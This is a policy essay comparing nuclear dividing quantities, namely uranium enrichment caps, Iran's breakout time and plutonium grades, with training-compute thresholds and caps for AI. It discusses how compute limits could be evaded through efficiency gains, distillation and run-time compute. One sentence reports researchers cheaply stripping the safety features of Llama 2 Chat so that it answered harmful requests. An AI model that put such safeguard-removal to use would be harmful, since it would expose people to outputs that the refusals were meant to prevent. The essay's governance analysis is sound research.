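| Natural uranium | 5,400 SWU | 5.4 years | 9 weeks |

The results run from less than two days to more than five years. If Iran has no working centrifuges, the formula divides by zero and gives no breakout time until Iran builds some. Set-up time, normally a correction of a few weeks, could be the largest term if Iran has to dig out its uranium or rebuild a plant.

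An analyst can still make a conditional estimate, such as seven weeks if enough 60 percent uranium survived and Iran has 170 working machines. Such estimates help governments plan for bad cases, but they are not estimates of Iran's actual breakout time, because no public evidence supports choosing one cell of the table over another.

Governments also cannot compare breakout time with the time they need to detect a breakout, because Heinonen's estimates of detection time assumed that inspectors could visit and take samples. Without inspections, detection depends on satellites and spies, and nobody can promise that it will happen within a given period.

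Any breakout figure depends on inspectors' data as well as physics. Physics determines how much enrichment work a given stock still needs, while inspectors report the stock's weight, its enrichment level and the number of centrifuges. Their records also helped establish what an IR-1 centrifuge can do, and the United States reportedly had its own cascade of IR-1s to test its assumptions. Iran's advanced centrifuges have no comparable public record, so estimates that depend on them were less certain even when inspectors could count the machines.

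A ban on enrichment also depends on inspection. Earlier Security Council resolutions requiring Iran to suspend all enrichment came back into force on 28 September 2025, though Iran considers them void. In February 2026 the IAEA could not say whether Iran had complied, because it could not enter any of the enrichment plants.

### Whether the limits worked

The IAEA monitored Iran's nuclear commitments under the agreement from January 2016 until Iran began abandoning them in May 2019. In January 2019, eight months after the United States withdrew, US intelligence director Dan Coats still gave a breakout estimate similar to the Obama administration's, which was about twelve months. When Iran exceeded the limits, its breakout time fell roughly as the formula predicts. This is good evidence that the limits kept breakout time near a year while Iran observed them and inspectors could check.

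The record is much weaker evidence that the limits prevented a bomb. American intelligence agencies saw no decision to build one in 2007 or in early 2016, just after the limits took effect, and the State Department saw none in 2020, when Iran was exceeding the limits. If Iran's leaders did not intend to build a weapon in those years, there was no attempt for the limits to stop. The limits may have made an attempt less attractive, but the record isn't enough to separate that effect from Iran's other reasons for holding back.

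It is also impossible to tell whether Iran would have observed the limits until they expired. Supporters of the agreement can point out that Iran complied for a year after the American withdrawal, and critics can point out that it exceeded the stockpile limit within two months of changing course. Because the United States had already withdrawn, Iran's enrichment of uranium to 60 percent in 2021 does not establish that the limits would have failed if both sides had kept the agreement. But it shows that the limits could not last once the bargain behind them broke down, because Iran still had the plants, centrifuges and knowledge to exceed them.

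## What a workable dividing quantity needs: uranium compared with plutonium

A dividing quantity is a number that separates a benign form of a technology from a dangerous one. The enrichment level has been used this way for uranium since 1954, with mixed success. The six conditions below are generalisations from the uranium record. No treaty or IAEA document lists them, and the scores are judgments.

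| Condition | Score for enrichment | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider can measure the number | Strong | Inspectors can sample and weigh declared uranium themselves |
| The number has a causal link to the harm | Strong | Below about 5 or 6% an explosive chain reaction is impossible, and above that a weapon needs less uranium as enrichment rises |
| Most benign uses fall well below the dangerous value | Fair, and getting worse | Most power reactors use 3 to 5%, but many new designs need HALEU |
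| The distance to the dangerous form converts into time | Strong while inspectors have access | The remaining separative work divided by capacity gives breakout time |
| Technical progress does not move the dangerous value | Strong for enrichment technology, weaker for weapon design | Better centrifuges work faster but do not reduce the material a bomb needs |
| A state cannot easily bypass the limit | Weak | A state can build a secret plant or use plutonium |

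A number can meet several of these conditions and still be useless as a dividing line. Plant capacity, for example, can be checked by counting centrifuges, and it determines how fast a state could make weapons-grade uranium. But supplying a power reactor takes far more capacity than making the material for a bomb, so a cap that allowed the first would also allow the second. The enrichment level avoids this problem because ordinary reactors need a lower level than a bomb does.

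Measured by enrichment work, reactor fuel is already closer to weapons-grade uranium than the percentages suggest, and HALEU is closer still. Kemp and colleagues warn that using HALEU widely without restrictions would eliminate "the sharp distinction between peaceful and nonpeaceful nuclear programs", though other specialists dispute how usable HALEU is in weapons.

Inspectors can measure nuclear material reliably for legal as well as physical reasons. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the model for safeguards agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, gives inspectors the right to make independent measurements of all the material under safeguards, so they do not have to trust the state's own records. The right is of little use when a state keeps inspectors out, as Iran has done at its bombed sites.

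### Better centrifuges and the same bomb

Enrichment technology has improved since the first plants. Based on the World Nuclear Association's energy-use figures, the 5,400 SWU needed for one significant quantity would take about 13.5 million kilowatt-hours in a gaseous diffusion plant and about 270,000 in a modern centrifuge plant. Centrifuges themselves have also improved. The table shows how long 5,060 machines of each type would take to produce one significant quantity from natural uranium, excluding set-up time.

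| Centrifuge | Output per machine | Time needed | Uranium-235 needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR-1 | 1 SWU a year | 12.8 months | 25 kg |
| IR-2m | 3.6 SWU a year | 3.6 months | 25 kg |
| IR-6 | 6 SWU a year | 2.1 months | 25 kg |

The last column stays the same because the amount of uranium-235 a bomb needs depends on how uranium behaves in a chain reaction and on the weapon's design, not on how the state enriched the uranium. A better centrifuge therefore shortens the time to a bomb but does not make uranium enriched to 3.67 percent any more explosive.

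Better centrifuges don't reduce the amount of uranium-235 needed for a bomb, so negotiators can update the limits without redefining the danger. If they had wanted to allow IR-6s in 2015, they could have kept the same breakout time by permitting about 840 of them instead of 5,060 IR-1s, without changing the enrichment cap or the stockpile limit. If better centrifuges also reduced the amount of uranium-235 needed, negotiators would have to reconsider what counts as dangerous after every improvement.

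Machine limits need updating as centrifuges improve, and the JCPOA handled this by restricting centrifuge development. Under the EEAS's text of Annex I, Iran could build and test only the centrifuge types the agreement named. For ten years it could model new types on a computer but needed approval from the Joint Commission, the body through which the parties supervised the agreement, before testing a prototype.

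The 25-kilogram figure depends on more than physics. According to an article by Lyman that Moore quotes, it has stood since the IAEA's first safeguards glossary in 1980, partly because changing a significant quantity would be expensive and politically difficult. Progress in weapon design could also reduce the amount of material a state needs. Kemp and colleagues note that computational tools for designing weapons have spread worldwide, which makes it more important to control materials that specialists once considered marginal. But even the best design cannot turn ordinary reactor fuel into a bomb, so the lower end of the enrichment scale is much more secure than the range between 10 and 20 percent.

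### Why plutonium has no isotopic line

Plutonium also comes in mixtures of isotopes, and specialists grade it by its share of plutonium-239, the isotope most useful in weapons. The US Department of Energy's *Reactor-Grade and Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Nuclear Explosives* (1997) describes weapons-grade plutonium as typically about 93 percent plutonium-239. Fuel-grade plutonium has 80 to 93 percent, and reactor-grade has less than 80 percent. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more the other isotopes build up, so spent fuel from power reactors normally contains reactor-grade plutonium.

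A line at 80 percent has some initial appeal because inspectors could measure it and the plutonium from ordinary power reactors would fall on the benign side. The idea of making plutonium safe by changing its composition dates back to the start of nuclear arms control. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, an American plan for international control that the State Department published in March 1946, relied partly on "denaturing" uranium-235 and plutonium to make them hard to use in explosives but still suitable for peaceful purposes. Time magazine called this claim the plan's "heart & soul" because the plan would have distributed denatured material freely.

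Doubts about denaturing emerged within twelve days of publication, when the State Department (1946) released comments from scientists who had worked on the wartime bomb project. It did so because secrecy about the technical facts had led to "some public misunderstanding" of how much safety denaturing could offer.

An enrichment cap is a sound idea for uranium because enough uranium-238 makes an explosion impossible. Plutonium from power reactors contains nothing that has this effect. The US Department of Energy concluded that virtually any combination of plutonium isotopes can be used in a weapon. The less useful isotopes add heat and radiation and can reduce the explosive yield, but the department judged that even a simple weapon made from reactor-grade plutonium would reliably yield one or a few kilotons. An advanced nuclear state could use the same material to make weapons broadly comparable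 to those it makes from weapons-grade plutonium. A team that assessed the issue for the department wrote, "All plutonium is good plutonium; some is better than other," in a passage reproduced in CCNR's *All Plutonium*.

The best argument for a line between grades of plutonium is that states have behaved as if the grade mattered. Every state that had built plutonium weapons by 1997 had chosen weapons-grade plutonium for them, and in the 1980s the United States considered spending billions of dollars on a plant to upgrade reactor-grade material. The US Department of Energy accepts both facts but attributes the preference to convenience, since reactor-grade plutonium makes a weapon more complex to design, build and handle. A state or group without better material might use it anyway. This answer is persuasive, because the preferences of states that had a choice are weak evidence of what a state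 without one would do.

The test record is less conclusive. In 1962 the United States successfully tested a weapon made with what it called reactor-grade plutonium, a fact it declassified in 1977. Jones (2013), in *1962 Nuclear Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium*, notes that the test should have settled the question but has instead caused some of the most controversy. The government released only a few details, including that the yield was below 20 kilotons and that the plutonium came from Britain. Outsiders therefore have to rely mainly on the official assessment, as they do for HALEU.

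An 80 percent line would meet the measurement and gap conditions but not the causation condition, because material on the benign side could still be used in a bomb. It would also be easy to get around, since a reactor operator can produce higher-grade plutonium by removing the fuel early.

The IAEA accordingly treats nearly all plutonium alike. Under its model agreement, a kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram whatever its isotopes, while a kilogram of uranium enriched to 3.67 percent counts as about 0.0013. The IAEA exempts small amounts of any plutonium at a state's request, but its only exemption based on isotopes is for plutonium that is more than 80 percent plutonium-238, which generates too much heat for a practical weapon. That threshold does not help separate civil from military programmes, because the plutonium in ordinary spent fuel contains far less plutonium-238.

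The significant quantity for plutonium, 8 kilograms, could not serve as a cap on a country with nuclear power either, because a large reactor produces many times that amount in its spent fuel every year.

### Limits on activities and facilities

Governments have restricted the steps needed to obtain plutonium rather than drawing a line between its grades. A state has to make plutonium in a reactor and then separate it chemically from the spent fuel, a step called reprocessing. The 1946 plan included this approach alongside denaturing. An international authority would have carried out all dangerous activities, and countries would have needed only a licence for safe ones. Governments never adopted the plan, but the JCPOA applied similar reasoning to one country.

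The main concern was the heavy-water reactor at Arak, which was nearly complete in 2015. Heavy water lets a reactor run on natural uranium. Chin and Lincy write that the original 40-megawatt design would have given Iran "weapon quantities of plutonium" in its spent fuel. Annex I restricted each step between the reactor and a weapon:

| Step | Restriction on Iran | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Producing plutonium | Remove the reactor's core vessel and fill it with concrete; rebuild the reactor at no more than 20 megawatts, so as to minimise plutonium and make none of weapons grade in normal operation | No end date |
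| Keeping spent fuel from Arak | Ship it abroad within a year of unloading, or when the recipient considers it safe to move | Lifetime of the reactor |
| Separating plutonium | No reprocessing, and no facilities capable of it, except to make isotopes for medicine and industry | 15 years |
| Making metal | No production or shaping of plutonium or uranium metal | 15 years |

Shipping the spent fuel out matters because a ban on reprocessing would not by itself remove the plutonium from the country. The IAEA estimates that a state could turn plutonium in spent fuel into weapon components in one to three months, compared with one to three weeks for pure plutonium compounds. Both estimates assume that the state already has the necessary plants. A state with neither spent fuel nor a reprocessing plant would need much longer.

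The restrictions still needed some numerical limits. Hot cells, the shielded rooms in which technicians handle highly radioactive material, can be used to make medical isotopes but also to separate plutonium. The EEAS text allowed Iran hot cells of less than 6 cubic metres and required the Joint Commission's approval for anything larger. An inspector can check the size of a room without knowing what the operator plans to do in it.

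None of Iran's main breaches between 2019 and 2021 involved separating plutonium. This is only modest evidence that the restrictions worked, because Arak had no usable core and its centrifuges already gave Iran a faster route to weapons material.

### Choosing between a quantity and an activity

A regime can do without a dividing quantity if the dangerous step needs a facility that outsiders can recognise. Inspectors then only have to establish whether the facility exists and is operating, not how far a permitted activity has gone. Plutonium meets this requirement fairly well. Reactors that produce it in quantity release a lot of heat, and reprocessing needs heavy shielding because spent fuel is intensely radioactive. Better technology is unlikely to remove either feature.

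Enrichment plants were once just as conspicuous. The State Department's 1946 report described the American plants at Oak Ridge as "huge and bulky in the extreme" and said such plants would probably always be so, but cautioned that this was not a law of nature. Centrifuges later made smaller plants possible, and Iran built one inside a mountain. A rule that depends on recognisable facilities can therefore weaken as technology improves, even if the amount of material needed for a bomb stays the same.

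Nuclear material and activities can be recognisable and still be hidden. The IAEA changed its approach in the 1990s after discovering undeclared nuclear material and activities in some states with comprehensive safeguards agreements. The agency's glossary includes a path to a weapon in which a state takes fuel from a declared store and secretly reprocesses it at a declared facility.

A ban is more disruptive when more benign uses depend on the banned step. Most power reactors run on enriched uranium and never need separated plutonium, so a country can ban reprocessing and still generate nuclear power. If it bans enrichment, it has to buy its reactor fuel from abroad, because the centrifuges that can enrich uranium for bombs also enrich it for reactors. A numerical cap on uranium enrichment lets the benign use continue but requires constant measurement.

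Even the plutonium restrictions ruled out legitimate activities. Iran could not recycle plutonium as reactor fuel, and it had to send irradiated fuel abroad for destructive testing, although the other parties promised it access to their laboratories. It also agreed to sell its surplus heavy water and declared that its future reactors would use ordinary water. These were fairly small losses for a country without a reprocessing industry, but the same rules would close France's established one.

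The restrictions also increased Iran's civil need for enrichment. The original Arak reactor would have run on natural uranium, while each full core of the new design needed about 350 kilograms of uranium oxide enriched to up to 3.67 percent. An international partnership that included Iran was to make the first load abroad, but the permitted centrifuges would have needed three to four months to produce the enriched uranium for a later one.

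## Training compute as a dividing quantity for AI

Lawmakers who want to separate ordinary AI models from potentially dangerous ones have mostly relied on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training compute resembles separative work, the measure of enrichment effort, because large amounts of either require expensive machines that outsiders might find. But the compute needed for a given AI capability falls every year, while the separative work needed for a bomb's worth of uranium stays the same.

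### How to estimate training compute

The models behind today's chatbots are neural networks, which contain billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. During training, a computer feeds the network text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and adjusts the parameters to make the network better at predicting the next token. Developers count the arithmetic this takes in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication, and measure the speed of a chip or data centre in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

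The usual estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each training token, making a prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, for a total of about six operations per parameter. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

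The formula should count only the parameters that the network uses on each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting every parameter would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which would wrongly put the model above a legal threshold.

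A second method calculates training compute from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice and the length of the training run. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) assumes that an H100, an Nvidia AI chip, has a top speed of 990 trillion FLOP/s and reaches 30 percent of it. On those assumptions, 10,000 H100s would take about 25 days to train the 70-billion-parameter model.

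### Chips as centrifuges

Sastry and colleagues also set out the comparison with uranium in most detail. Both technologies depend on an input that is hard to produce, and both put it through a long and expensive process whose product can be useful or harmful. In their version a chip corresponds to a centrifuge, a data centre to an enrichment plant, and the training data to the material being processed. The last three rows of this table extend the comparison to the units:

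| Uranium enrichment | AI training |
|---|---|
| Uranium | Training data |
| Centrifuge | AI chip |
| Enrichment plant | Data centre |
| Plant capacity in SWU a year | Data centre capacity in FLOP/s |
| Separative work in SWU | Training compute in FLOP |
| Enrichment level | Capability |

On this reading, a limit on training compute is closer to a limit on separative work than to an enrichment cap. The difference hardly matters for uranium, because a formula gives the exact work needed to reach any enrichment level. There is no comparable formula for calculating a model's capability from its training compute. Developers can predict fairly well how much a larger run will improve a model's average accuracy, but not which tasks the model will be able to do.

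The table also has no row for better algorithms. A faster chip is like a better centrifuge, but a better training method reduces the computation needed, which has no counterpart in enrichment.

Sastry and colleagues call the analogy imperfect for several reasons. A capable model has many more uses than enriched uranium, so its owner's intentions are harder to infer. Chips are harder to detect at a border because they aren't radioactive. The most serious difference is that anyone can copy a trained model. A state that steals a bomb design still has to obtain the uranium, but someone who downloads a model's weights avoids the cost of training it.

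Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics in this literature often object that AI is general-purpose software, which spreads easily and is hard to inspect. Several of the proposals would therefore control chips, the physical part of AI. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where it fails, because we can still learn why a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI.

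### Thresholds that trigger duties

Existing laws set thresholds for training compute above which extra duties apply. In 2023 an executive order by President Biden required American developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. For models trained on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23 FLOP, a thousand times lower, because such models might help someone design a biological weapon. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

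The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its main threshold at 10^25 FLOP of training compute. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses a "systemic risk", and its provider must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also apply these duties to a model below the threshold. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, as a sign that a model that generates language, images or video is general-purpose. They also normally treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

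California and New York have kept the higher figure from the revoked order. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Its strictest requirements, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses 10^26.

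None of these laws bans a model for exceeding its compute threshold. Regulating capability would address the danger more directly, but Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that developers often discover what a model can do only after they have trained or even released it. They know the approximate compute in advance, so a compute threshold can apply before training starts.

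### Caps that would forbid larger models

A compute cap is an amount of training compute that nobody may exceed. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early attempt to write one into a treaty, based partly on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Two proposals from 2025 give exact figures.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide halt led by the United States and China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit organisation, fear that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could cause human extinction. *Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), proposes limits on training and on the speed at which a finished system may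 run.

| Rule or proposal | Figure | Consequence above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Presumed systemic risk, with extra duties |
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for biological sequence models | Reporting |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Safety and transparency duties |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Ban |
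| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP of training | Ban |
| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP, or 10^18 FLOP/s when running | Reporting |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP, or 10^20 FLOP/s when running | Ban |

The example model with 70 billion parameters would be illegal under the MIRI agreement. The EU's systemic-risk duties would not apply to it unless the Commission designated it, and Aguirre would not even require a report.

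The two caps differ by a factor of 1,000 because they serve different purposes. Aguirre set his above any model that existed in March 2025, to stop a runaway to superintelligence. He would control less powerful systems through strict liability and licensing. Scher and colleagues set theirs slightly below the compute used for models that were nearly the most capable at the time, to leave a margin for better algorithms. By their count, between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Nobody could recall the ones whose weights were public, so Scher and colleagues added the smaller cap on further training to prevent large improvements to those models.

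Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, so AI has no agreed minimum like the 5 or 6 percent enrichment below which uranium cannot explode.

The case for any compute line, whether it triggers duties or a ban, rests on four premises: outsiders can measure compute, capability rises with compute, dangerous systems need more compute than benign ones, and the amount needed for a dangerous system stays the same over time. Uranium enrichment level meets the corresponding conditions fairly well.

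### Measuring compute from outside

An inspector can sample uranium and measure its enrichment level without asking how the operator produced it. There is no equivalent test for the compute used to train a finished AI model. Someone with a copy can count the parameters, but the file doesn't record how many tokens the developer trained it on. An inspector therefore has to determine training compute from the developer's records or by monitoring the chips during the run.

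Chips are a good thing to monitor because few companies can make them. According to Belfield, the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have between one and three. Large data centres are also hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate one with the capacity of 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. The agreement they propose would still require any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility.

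A high compute threshold is much easier to enforce than a low one. A training run of 10^26 FLOP needs a site that satellites can see, while 1,000 H100s running at 30 percent of top speed could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 39 days.

Finding the chips also doesn't reveal what they are used for, since the same chips can be used to train a new model or run an old one. Scher and colleagues propose starting with ongoing physical access for inspectors. They estimate that chips with secure built-in monitoring would take another two to five years to develop. Sastry and colleagues warn that inspections could expose commercial and military secrets.

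Regulators must also decide which operations count. Aguirre would include data preparation and fine-tuning but leave out discarded trial models. Chips can also do arithmetic at lower precision, which lets them perform more operations per second. Scher and colleagues would count the operations performed or their equivalent at a standard precision, whichever is higher. These are solvable accounting problems, much like the question of which chemical forms of uranium counted towards Iran's 300 kilograms. Compute can be measured with a developer's cooperation or with inspectors in the data centre, but otherwise outsiders can estimate little more than computing capacity.

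### Whether capability follows compute

For more than a decade, developers have made models more capable largely by using more compute. According to Belfield, OpenAI used about 10,000 times as much compute to train GPT-4 as GPT-2, and GPT-4 was far more capable. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Companies probably would not have paid for that growth if it had not improved their models.

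In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, called the compute thresholds governments had chosen shortsighted and likely to fail. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and pointed to small models that outperformed much larger ones from a year or two earlier. If governments kept using thresholds, she wanted them to adjust the figures over time and combine compute with other measures of risk.

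Later models have supported much of her case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 did better on a range of tests, including PhD-level science questions. Some of its advantage probably comes from working through a problem at length before answering, which GPT-4.5 could not do, but a threshold based on training compute would still rank the two models in the wrong order.

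The EU threshold has the same weakness. GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train and is above the threshold. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, is much better at mathematics but is below the threshold, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP by Scher and colleagues' estimate. The Commission can still designate a model like DeepSeek-R1, but it would need evidence other than compute.

Hooker's examples mostly compare models from different years. Among models built at the same time with similar methods, the one trained with more compute is usually more capable, and new abilities are still most likely to appear first in the largest training runs. Compute is therefore a reasonable way to choose which of this year's models to examine, but it is unreliable for judging whether one of them is more dangerous than a model from three years ago.

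Capability is also only a proxy for danger, as Aguirre acknowledges. A model that writes excellent software might be just as good at finding flaws for an attacker to exploit, while another model trained with the same compute might do neither well.

### Whether benign systems need less

Most computing is far below any of these limits. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 percent of advanced chips produced in 2022 and less than one in 400,000 of all chips. They also estimate that renting enough computing for a 10^26-operation training run would cost at least $100 million. Their own assumptions about price and speed imply more than $500 million, since $100 million would pay only for a run the size of GPT-4's. A university laboratory or small company could not afford either amount, so a high threshold would affect almost no users.

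Having many small users is not enough to make AI comparable to uranium. Enrichment caps work because power reactors can run on uranium that is not enriched enough for a bomb. The most capable AI models have no such civilian grade. Hospitals, software companies and criminals may all want the same model, and all gain from the same improvements. Scher and colleagues admit that a cap at 10^24 FLOP would remove benefits along with dangers, although people could keep using existing models.

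Compute thresholds misclassify narrow scientific models in both directions. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10^23 FLOP to train, at most about a hundredth of GPT-4's compute, and outperformed people at its task. A biological model of similar size might help someone design a pathogen and still fall far below a general threshold, which is why the 2023 order set a lower figure for biological models. Sastry and colleagues conclude that compute rules suit dangers from a few very large general models, and that small specialised models need other policies.

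A uniform compute cap would also forbid some harmless large models, such as a system trained with 10^25 FLOP to drive cars or analyse medical images. Scher and colleagues would therefore let an international technical body authorise exceptions for driving, medicine and other activities it considers safe. These exceptions are sensible, but they depend on what a system is for and what it can do, as well as how much compute was used to train it.

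### The dangerous amount keeps falling

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields. It rises when researchers find better network designs, training methods or data. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that matching AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition system from 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019, or a gain of about 1.7-fold a year.

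Estimates for language models are higher. A 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the same figure, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) includes a more direct check, based on newer models that match the capabilities of older ones with less compute. The yearly reductions range from twofold to 400-fold, with a median near tenfold, and the paper calls the method quite unreliable because there are so few data. Converting short intervals into yearly rates can also produce absurd results. If two equally capable models appeared a month apart and the second used a fifth of the compute, the implied yearly gain would be 5^12, or about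 244 million-fold. MIRI proposed 60-fold a year, also in December 2025, which is within the paper's range but far above the earlier estimates.

Suppose a dangerous capability needs 10^26 FLOP today. The table shows how quickly the requirement would fall at each rate.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute needed after 3 years | Time until 10^24 FLOP is enough | Time until 10^22 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
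| 1.7-fold | 2 × 10^25 | 9 years | 17 years |
| 3-fold | 4 × 10^24 | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 6-fold | 5 × 10^23 | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| 10-fold | 10^23 | 2 years | 4 years |
| 60-fold | 5 × 10^20 | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and leave it unmonitored below 10^22. They calculate that 16 H100s, the most anyone could own outside a monitored facility, would take about a week to do 10^22 FLOP. If training efficiency improved threefold each year, a capability that needs one of the largest data centres today could be trained on such a cluster in less than nine years. If it improved 60-fold each year, the same cluster could complete the training in about eight hours after three years.

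The 60-fold rate is the least certain, and three years of gains at that pace may not be possible. All these rates come from performance on tests, so nobody knows whether the compute needed for a specific dangerous ability falls equally fast. But the objection doesn't depend on the highest rates. At twofold a year, the low end of the range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 10^24 FLOP would still be enough in less than seven years.

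If the separative work needed for a bomb fell threefold a year, the 5,400 SWU for one significant quantity would shrink to 200 after three years. The 5,060 centrifuges that Iran could operate under the 2015 agreement would then need two weeks instead of more than a year. Negotiators would have had to cut the number of machines every year to keep the breakout time constant.

Cheaper hardware adds to the problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that the amount of computing a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year. Combined with a threefold annual gain in efficiency, this would cut the cost of a capability from $100 million to about $1.7 million in three years. Cheaper hardware doesn't change a run's FLOP count, but it lets more people afford the run and shrinks the site that inspectors have to find.

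### Run-time compute and distillation

Uranium leaves an enrichment plant at a fixed enrichment level, but an AI model can perform better after training if its user uses more compute for each answer. The model might work through a problem in many steps, or produce many solutions and pick the best. Scher and colleagues describe this as an early sign that their agreement could become less effective, and warn that controls on running models would be more intrusive than controls on training them.

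Aguirre's proposal deals with this more directly. It caps the total compute behind any output, including training, at 10^27 FLOP, and caps the system's speed at 10^20 FLOP/s, about the combined top speed of 100,000 H100s. A system running at that speed would take nearly four months to use 10^27 FLOP. These limits would stop enormous efforts, but they would allow a great deal of run-time compute on a model whose training was well below the cap.

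Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. The small model can acquire much of the stronger model's skill with a fraction of the compute, so counting only its own training compute would make it look harmless. Aguirre would add the stronger model's training compute to the total. The EU AI Act also counts compute used to generate synthetic training data, but that is much less than the compute used to train the stronger model.

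Aguirre's rule closes the loophole in principle, but a developer who distils a competitor's model may not know how much compute went into it, and an inspector may not be able to tell where the training text came from. Ordinary web pages now contain text from many AI models, which makes it even harder to decide where to stop counting compute.

Small modifications can matter as well. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who used one chip and $200 to remove the safety features of Meta's Llama 2 Chat, whose weights were public. The model then answered most harmful requests it had previously refused, although it hadn't become more capable. A modification that small would fall below any practical compute limit.

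### First filters, moving lines and limits on research

In 2024 Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds as a first filter. A threshold identifies the models that deserve a closer look, and regulators then use other evidence, especially capability tests, to decide which precautions are necessary. This answers much of Hooker's criticism. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer has to do some testing, which costs little compared with a training run of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Missing a dangerous model is a more serious error, and it will become more common as efficiency rises.

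The same defence doesn't work for a cap, where compute decides whether the developer may train the model at all. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capability, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before it is trained. They accept a crude limit because they think one mistake could be irreversible. How persuasive their argument is depends mainly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is.

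Regulators can also change the threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests lowering it whenever a new model reaches an existing level of capability with less compute, and notes that the European Commission can already change the EU threshold without full parliamentary approval. Sastry and colleagues recommend a review at least every year. Under the MIRI agreement, the head of the technical body could change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it.

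Advocates of thresholds disagree about whether the line should rise or fall over time. Belfield expects it to rise so that it keeps covering only a few frontier models, while Aguirre, and Scher and colleagues, expect to lower it as algorithms improve. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, a line that starts at 10^26 would, after three years, be at about 10^28 if it rose with frontier compute and 4 × 10^24 if it fell with efficiency gains, a difference of more than 3,000-fold.

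There are good arguments for both raising and lowering the threshold over time. The largest developers usually reach a new capability first, so a rising threshold keeps attention on the models most likely to bring surprises. Sastry and colleagues suggest that compute rules affect when a capability spreads more than whether it does, and that society can use the delay to build defences. But a capability that could help someone cause an epidemic remains dangerous after better models appear. If defences aren't ready, only a falling threshold will keep covering that capability, and it will cover more developers and smaller clusters every year.

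Scher and colleagues therefore want to slow the efficiency gains by restricting research. Their MIRI agreement would prohibit work on more efficient general AI and allow only methods on an approved list in monitored training runs. The 2015 Iran agreement restricted centrifuge research to control how fast Iran could enrich uranium, whereas the MIRI agreement would need research limits to keep its compute limit meaningful.

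Compute limits might help a little here, because researchers need compute to test new ideas at scale. Scher and colleagues also estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough to monitor through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblower protection. But this is the hardest part of the proposal to verify, because ideas leave much less physical evidence than data centres and a single one can matter a great deal. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, according to an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that AI systems may automate much of this research relatively early, which would make counting human experts a less useful way to judge its pace.

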